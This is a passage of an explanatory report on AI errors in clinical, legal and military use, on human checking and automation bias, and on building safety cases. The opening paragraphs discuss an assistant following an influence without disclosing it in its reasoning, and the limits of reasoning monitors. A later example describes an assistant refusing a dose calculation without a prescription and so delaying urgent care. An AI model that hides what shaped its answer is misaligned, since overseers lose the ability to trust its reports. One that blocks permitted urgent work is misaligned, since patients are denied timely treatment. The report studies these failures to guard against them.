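
Written reasoning can also reveal faults, but it can't rule them out. If the assistant writes that it chose a dose because the consultant suggested it, the hospital has found a problem worth investigating. But the assistant may also follow the suggestion without mentioning it. The hospital can measure the suggestion's influence directly by asking the same questions with and without it and counting how often the dose changes. This test doesn't require reading any reasoning, and it works on any commercial product.

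If a vendor offers monitoring of the model's reasoning as a safeguard, the assessor needs to know whether the monitor reads the original text or a summary, whether any training penalised what the model wrote, and how many planted faults the monitor catches with and without the reasoning. Li and colleagues propose labelling each link in the argument for such a safeguard as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their study of models that deferred to authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer could too, so the reasoning added no benefit that the test could measure.

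Hospitals mostly cannot obtain evidence from inside the model, because it requires access to the weights and specialists who can interpret the results. Developers can use this evidence to investigate an error after it happens and to find places to look for similar errors, as with the circuit for familiar names. A hospital could act on the finding about that circuit by testing the assistant on drugs that are widely discussed but rarely prescribed.

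## How often do these systems err in hospitals, courts and military use?

Studies of AI systems in use differ in what they count. Some count false statements in the model's output, and others count errors that reached a decision, such as a prescription, a court filing or a choice of target. Very few count the people harmed. That number may be much lower than the number of errors, since most of a dosing assistant's wrong answers, for example, may never hurt anyone, either because they are minor or because staff catch them.

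### Summaries of hospital records

Epic, which sells patient-record software, offers a generative AI tool that summarises a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated the tool across seven hospitals in a preprint from August 2026. The health technology company Yesil Science reports in its article *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) that 11.79% of the content in the summaries was hallucinated.

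An automated detector produced that figure. It divided 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged roughly seven units per summary. Physicians checked the detector on only five summaries and disagreed with it on about nine of 295 units. If they would disagree equally often on the rest, the true rate is between about 9%, if the detector's mistakes are mostly false alarms, and 15%, if they are mostly misses. Five summaries are too few to be confident of that range. The article calls the flagged units fabricated but doesn't separate trivial errors from serious ones, so a wrong date may count as much as an invented allergy.

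The summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so the summaries may still have covered everything important, but an allergy that appears in a single old note would be easy to miss. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning, so a doctor who has checked one summary can't assume that the next will be equally accurate.

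### Notes written from consultations

Language models can also turn the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted the fabrications and omissions in such notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

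A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support. An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that had no counterpart in the note. Either one was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
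| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note (derived) | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note (derived) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

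Error rates depended heavily on the prompt and workflow. One change of prompt cut major omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The average rates therefore don't describe any particular product.

The study is also limited as evidence about hospitals. It used mock consultations and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and every author worked for Tortus AI, the company that built the system. "Major" refers to the harm an error could have caused a real patient.

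### Do doctors write more accurate records?

Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found that human-written clinical notes averaged one error and four omissions each, compared with 0.4 and 3.8 for the model's notes. The two studies may have counted errors differently, but Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript. Those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

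*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, reached a similar overall verdict. In it, 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and rated the two kinds about equally good overall. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation quotes the researchers as finding more omissions and inaccuracies in the model's summaries, but just as many hallucination-type errors in the physicians'. Some of the physicians' apparent inventions may have been true, because a doctor, unlike a model that has only the notes, can know things about a patient that nobody wrote down.

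Serious errors may be more common in ward-round records from large language models than in those from physicians, but the counts are small. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared records for patients with acute poisoning, 256 each from DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians. Reviewers rated 8 of DeepSeek's records, 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the physicians' as having high potential for harm. The errors included leaving out critical examination findings and recommending too little nursing care for critically ill patients. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.02), but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.16, so chance could explain the difference.

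Two hospital pilots of AI-drafted summaries had different results. At NYU Langone, junior doctors used AI drafts to summarise some of 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that they edited the AI drafts less than human-written ones, although senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. At Stanford, 11 physicians used a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks, and TechTarget reports that its summaries had low potential for harm. The physicians could choose whether to use the system's drafts, so the results depend partly on their choices.

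### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

The fullest evidence about errors, decisions and harm comes from one tool, AI Consult, which Penda Health built into the records software at its clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses a general-purpose OpenAI model to read what the clinical officer enters and comment on it.

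In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 consultation records from July to September 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 consultations (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or mistaken drug names. Actively harmful recommendations appeared in 115 (7.8%), so at least 65 consultations contained harmful advice without any hallucination. The reviewers judged the tool's guidance to be in line with local guidelines in all but 14 consultations, including most of those with harmful advice.

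Of the harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Most studies of hallucination don't count the errors that reached a decision. The tool also helped clinicians completely remove a risk present in their first notes in 118 consultations. By number, it prevented more risks than it introduced, but this comparison doesn't account for how serious each one was.

Penda then redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but can ignore its advice. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the new version, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.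 They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

Clinicians often made errors in both groups. The published reductions imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. These rates are high partly because the study defined errors broadly. A visit counted as having a diagnostic or treatment error if a physician rated that part of the record 1 or 2 out of 5, and the treatment faults physicians could list included missing advice to the patient as well as wrong drugs.

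The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing instead of the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, helped to write it and selected the physicians. Still, the random assignment and blinded ratings make it likely that at least some of the effect is real.

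Korom and colleagues also looked for harm. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about other patients. Two of the patients died, one from each group. In both cases the tool had generated red alerts that might have helped. One patient's clinician had no access to them, and it is unclear whether the other's saw them. No harm was traced to the tool's advice in any of the reports, but in three of the cases the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative.

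### Fewer errors without measurably better outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult that measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned their clinicians to work with or without the tool. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

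In the trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). In the records that experts reviewed, notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better when clinicians had the tool.

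These results can all be true. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and many of the mistakes that experts find in a record may not affect whether someone recovers within two weeks. For the same reason, harmful advice could have gone unnoticed in the main results. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs linked to red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

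Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare, serious harm. Detecting a modest difference in events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Most studies don't assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only one analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also quotes published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues) to 61.6%. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviews 11 studies, of which only two measured hallucination and none followed the use of a model in live care.

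Harm is also hard to trace. Penda could investigate the two deaths because its software logged every alert, including those it kept hidden from clinicians without access. But when one of the patients died, the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows whether that patient's clinician saw them. To learn from accidents, a hospital needs to record what the assistant displayed, who opened it and what they did next.

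### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' errors with AI are easier to find than doctors' because opposing lawyers and the judge can look up every case a filing cites. In a test published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University put legal questions to now-outdated versions of AI research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Although the products retrieved real legal documents before answering, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained hallucinations, meaning that the answers were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them.

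The best-known record of errors that reached a court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
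| December 2025 | 690 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |

The 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the April figure comes from Charlotin. The latest figure comes from Vaquill, a legal software company that checked the database on 12 October. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026.

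These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The total could rise because more people use AI, because courts check more carefully, or because models invent more citations. Models have improved since 2025, so wider use and closer checking are the more likely explanations.

The database also can't include errors that nobody noticed. Courts are more likely to notice an invented case than a real one cited for the wrong point of law. HalluHard found that web search mainly prevents invented sources, so the database may miss a growing share of AI errors. It excludes fake citations that did not come from AI, so it can't be used to compare AI errors with lawyers' own mistakes. It also doesn't measure harm, such as a client losing a case that accurate research would have won.

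### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a United Nations mission's report of 157 deaths. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Unlike in most hospital studies, the harm here is well documented, but AI's role in it is not.

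Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on an Iranian primary school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The fullest account of the intelligence failure is in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

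US Central Command, which directed the operation, used Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System. According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and its spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, those staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

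Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. But Maven is a whole platform, so its recommendation doesn't show that a language model was involved. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human did so in this case. Neither statement covers what information that person saw or how long they had to check it.

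Even if a language model was involved, it may not have hallucinated. A model that accurately summarised the old database entry would have described the school as a military site. The error would have been in the data and in the failure to connect the 2019 correction to the main database.

An official account could settle some of these questions. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

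The strike also can't show whether targeting is more or less accurate with AI than without it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but there is no public count of how many were mistakes. People have made similar errors without such systems. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed maps and databases that did not show its current location. A fair comparison would need the share of wrongly chosen targets under each method and the number of strikes, because a faster system can kill more people by mistake even if its recommendations are more accurate.

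## Do the people who check the output catch the errors?

Hospitals that use a language model usually have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. The safety this adds depends on how many errors the checker catches. If the dosing assistant gives 20 wrong answers a day, a checker who catches 90% of them lets 2 through, while one who catches a third lets about 13 through. At Penda Health's clinics, more than half of the tool's harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

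### How researchers measure automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. Automation bias often leads to over-reliance, which is the failure to correct a wrong recommendation. But people can also miss an error because they lack time or don't know the right answer.

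To measure it, researchers ask people to answer a question unaided, show them the model's answer, and let them change their own. Some of the model's answers have to be wrong, because a person who accepts everything looks like a good checker as long as the advice is right. Two rates describe the result:

adoption rate = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all wrong answers followed by right advice

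resistance rate = right answers kept after wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always followed the advice would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 dermatology questions. The advice came from CORA, a system that combines an open model with retrieval and cites medical texts. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their adoption and resistance rates were both about 64%.

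The published counts also show how often the physicians caught CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those, about a third. Their first answer had been right in 48 of the 92, but they abandoned it in 17. In the other 44, their first answer was wrong and they never corrected it. The researchers had told them not to consult textbooks or colleagues, so a pharmacist who looks up each dose in a current drug list should do better.

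### Trials with planted errors

Training doctors to use language models critically does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received sound recommendations throughout, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

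The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

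The trial had no unaided group, so part of the gap could have arisen because good advice helped the other physicians. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital could build the same trust by accident if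 it first tried its assistant on easy questions.

Planted errors are much more common in these experiments than real errors would be in most hospitals, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual care, checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence against uncritical copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

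### People who don't know the subject

Members of the public are even less likely to recognise a wrong answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

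Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a model. Users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When a model did mention one, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were relevant. In users' final answers, 39% of the conditions were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

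The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a hospital still needs to test an assistant with the people who will use it. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on individual scenarios did not predict how people would do.

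Longer explanations can make people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. They were more confident when explanations were long than when they were short, but their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The internal probabilities of the models, which are now outdated, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

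Experts may get more from an explanation because they can check its steps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study in radiology, found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct a model's errors. But the kind of explanation matters. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, cites a trial in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations.

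### Why review may weaken as models improve

Suppose a better model cuts the dosing assistant's wrong answers from 20 a day to 2. A pharmacist who spends a minute on each of the 1,000 answers still has almost 17 hours of work, but now finds at most two errors. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase, tend to miss it more often than if it were common. The hospital may also decide that finding so few errors isn't worth the money.

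If the pharmacist's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, one wrong answer would get through each day. That is still fewer than the two a day that got through with the old model, and even a pharmacist who caught nothing would let through only two, no more than with the old model. The danger is that the hospital still assumes a 90% catch rate and expects one missed error every five days, when it actually has five.

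Checkers also introduce errors. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A pharmacist knows far more than those participants, but one who wrongly changed 1% of the right doses would still add about ten errors a day. That might be acceptable if the pharmacist also removed 18 errors a day, but not if there were only two to remove.

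The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) argue in *First, do NOHARM* that high accuracy encourages people to accept errors without noticing them, although they did not test this. They did find that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' medical recommendations. A checker who reads only the output can easily miss an omission, because nothing in the text is wrong.

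### Showing uncertainty

A system can flag doubtful answers for the checker. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by analysing only responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at judging whether an answer was right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most didn't know the subject, so realising that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. A nurse who doubted an answer could at least pass the question to a pharmacist.

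A trial with doctors provides better evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw all these cues together, the trial can't show which helped.

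A traffic-light rating takes only a moment to read, and most of the extra work is in computing it. According to Veeva, which lists clinical trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced the rating. Testing with planted errors may make this method look better than it is, because the three models might well have diagnosed the case correctly themselves. When Sánchez tested models from six companies on financial documents, they tended to fail on the same questions. If all three raters share a mistake, it could get a green light, and a doctor might then be less careful than if there were no light at all.

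### Linking claims to sources

Citations let the checker compare an answer with its source. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own answers.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
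| Kept a right answer after wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to take CORA's citations seriously. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations thought they supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the claim, and when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up.

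These figures come from only 48 decisions in which CORA contradicted a right answer, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Questions on which a wrong answer seems well supported may be harder. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations helped overall.

Checking sources takes time. The researchers expected the physicians to need 20 to 30 minutes for the 16 questions, or one to two minutes each, including their unaided answers. The sources were short extracts in which software had highlighted the relevant sentences. Finding a kidney warning in a full guideline would take longer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject.

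### Asking for the person's answer first

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the model's can't simply use the model's answer as their starting point. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. The clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between answering first and seeing the analysis first was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points.

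Answering first therefore had no demonstrated benefit, and results on the final diagnosis and next steps were significantly worse. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when participants answered first and 631 when the model did. That difference was not significant either, though it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

The trial is a weak test of protection against the model's errors, because the researchers did not plant any errors and the model scored 87% on its own. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's should help most when the model is wrong, but it may also make people reject good advice. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right.

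Part of the problem was that the clinicians' answers influenced the model. When the model received them along with the case, its analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it analyzed the case without them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence, which can help or harm. A developer can prevent it by withholding the clinician's answer until the model has produced its own.

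### Seeding known errors

A hospital could also mix deliberate errors into the answers that staff check. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If the improved dosing assistant makes 2 errors in 1,000 answers, adding 20 wrong answers would raise the error rate in the answers the pharmacist checks from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 46. At a minute each, checking the added answers would take 20 minutes a day.

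Seeding also measures the catch rate, which the other remedies don't. If the pharmacist caught 16 of the 20 seeded errors on one day, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. After a month with 480 of 600 caught, the range would narrow to about 77% to 83%. The estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the pharmacist misses a seeded error, the software must withdraw it before it reaches a patient. The trials with planted errors measured how doctors respond to bad advice, so they don't show whether regular seeding keeps people alert.

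### When do people and models do better together?

*AI Consilium* cites a review in which clinicians using a language model made better diagnoses on average than clinicians alone, although the studies varied and many had a substantial risk of bias. It also cites a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer.

It is harder for a person using a model to do better than both the person alone and the model alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right 82.6% of the time with CORA's help, but judging from the counts, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Everett and colleagues also found no advantage for people using a model over the model alone.

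This is often because people reject good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians wrote better treatment plans when they could use GPT-5.4, but many leading models still scored higher on their own. The physicians had left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This was calculated after the fact, but it shows that the physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes. Only making doctors more sceptical could therefore lose some of the benefit.

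Dividing the work deliberately may be more effective. Everett and colleagues cite breast cancer research, which did not use language models, as an example of how a team can outperform both of its members. In that research, a program learned to be strongest where pathologists were weakest and learned when to ask for their opinion. For the dosing assistant, a nurse could confirm the child's weight, which the model can't verify, while ordinary software checks the calculation and the pharmacist concentrates on unusual patients.

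## How is this evidence turned into a safety argument?

Suppose a hospital has measured how often its dosing assistant is wrong, how many of the errors a detector flags and how many its staff catch. A safety case connects these measurements to the hospital's decision about whether to switch the assistant on. It sets out what each measurement shows, why together they are enough, and what could prove that reasoning wrong.

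*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under older rules, regulators told companies which precautions to take, whereas with a safety case the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. This suits language models, which change faster than regulators can rewrite detailed rules.

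Little firm evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### What a safety case contains

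A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the dosing assistant is acceptably safe". The *context* makes the claim specific enough to test. In this example, the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day about adult doses on general wards, using one named version of a model and the hospital's own drug list. Suppose mistakes by staff who looked up doses in printed tables used to injure about ten patients a year, and the hospital defines "acceptably safe" as no more than five such injuries a year.

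The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the assistant, it might be: "A wrong dose injures a patient only if the assistant gives it, the detector misses it and a clinician acts on it. Few wrong doses meet all three conditions, and most of those do no harm." The *evidence* is what supports each step, and a *defeater* is a reason the argument may fail.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | A possible defeater |
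|---|---|---|
| About 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong | Pharmacists checked a random sample of real answers | The sample came from day shifts, and night staff ask different questions |
| The detector flags 16 of the 20 | A test on the hospital's own labelled answers | The vendor has changed the model since the test |
| Clinicians catch three in four wrong answers | A month of planted errors | The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones |
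| One in 100 of the wrong doses that they miss injures a patient | Records of past dosing errors | Staff reported few of the errors that did no harm |

A defeater can contradict the claim, as when six patients suffer insulin overdoses in the first month. It can also show that the evidence is wrong, perhaps because someone marked the test answers against an outdated drug list. Or it can show that the evidence is right but doesn't support the claim. For example, if the detector was tested on only ten common drugs, a good result is little evidence of how well it handles the rest of the list. The hospital can respond with more evidence, narrow the claim by excluding insulin, or record the defeater as an unresolved doubt.

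Defeaters are easy to confuse with hazards. The NASA presentation *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) points out that published examples of defeaters sometimes include equipment failures, such as a loss of power. An ordinary safety analysis should already have found such failures.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. A symbol marks any claim that nobody has supported yet, so gaps are easy to see. Habli and colleagues also attach a separate *confidence argument* to steps that the safety argument relies on heavily. For the dosing assistant, the most important confidence argument would explain why the hospital believes it has thought of every way a dose can go wrong.

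### From "the model hallucinates" to specific failures

Hazard analysis replaces the claim "the model hallucinates" with specific failures, each with its own consequences and remedy. The general claim is too vague for a safety case because it covers both a wrong date of birth and a thousandfold overdose.

Habli and colleagues give a worked example in which a neural network on a satellite looks for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To prevent this, the system has to identify 95% of the active fires in its images, place each within 200 metres of its true location, and report it within three hours of its start. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one. False alarms are therefore limited to 52 a month, the average for an existing alert service. Engineers can test each of these requirements, but they could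 not test a general instruction to be accurate. They still have to explain in the safety argument why missing one fire in 20 is tolerable.

Engineers can find the hazards with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that examines the instructions and information that people and machines pass to each other. For each instruction or piece of information, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late or continued for too long. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), a conference paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, applied STPA to language models in safety-critical work. It identified risks in how people interact with the model as well as in the model's behaviour.

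Applied to the dosing assistant, the method might give these results:

| What goes wrong | Specific failure | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | The assistant gives the standard dose without the warning about kidney failure | Ordinary software adds the warning from the drug list to every answer about that drug |
| The unit is wrong | It writes milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold overdose | The screen never shows a dose above the maximum in the drug list |
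| The patient is wrong | It uses the weight of the patient whose record was open before | The nurse scans the patient's wristband, and the answer shows the name and weight |
| Information is late | It relies on a kidney test from before the patient got worse | The assistant asks for a new result if the last one is more than a day old |
| Advice continues too long | It repeats a high starting dose on the second day | The software checks which doses the patient has already had |

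Only the wrong unit is clearly a hallucination. In the other rows, every statement in the answer could be true and have a source. A hospital that bought the model with the lowest hallucination rate could still have four of these five problems. Most of the remedies are outside the model, in the screen, the drug list and the nurse's routine.

A remedy can create a new hazard if the analyst doesn't know how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may ask the nurse to start the drug immediately and write the prescription later. An assistant that refused to calculate a dose without a prescription would follow the procedure but delay urgent treatment.

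### An argument with gaps

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, wrote a safety argument for software that lets a driver control a car by voice. The software transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model turns the text into a command that the car carries out. They focused on one hazardous event, delayed steering, and divided it by cause. The model might respond too slowly or fail to do what the driver intended.

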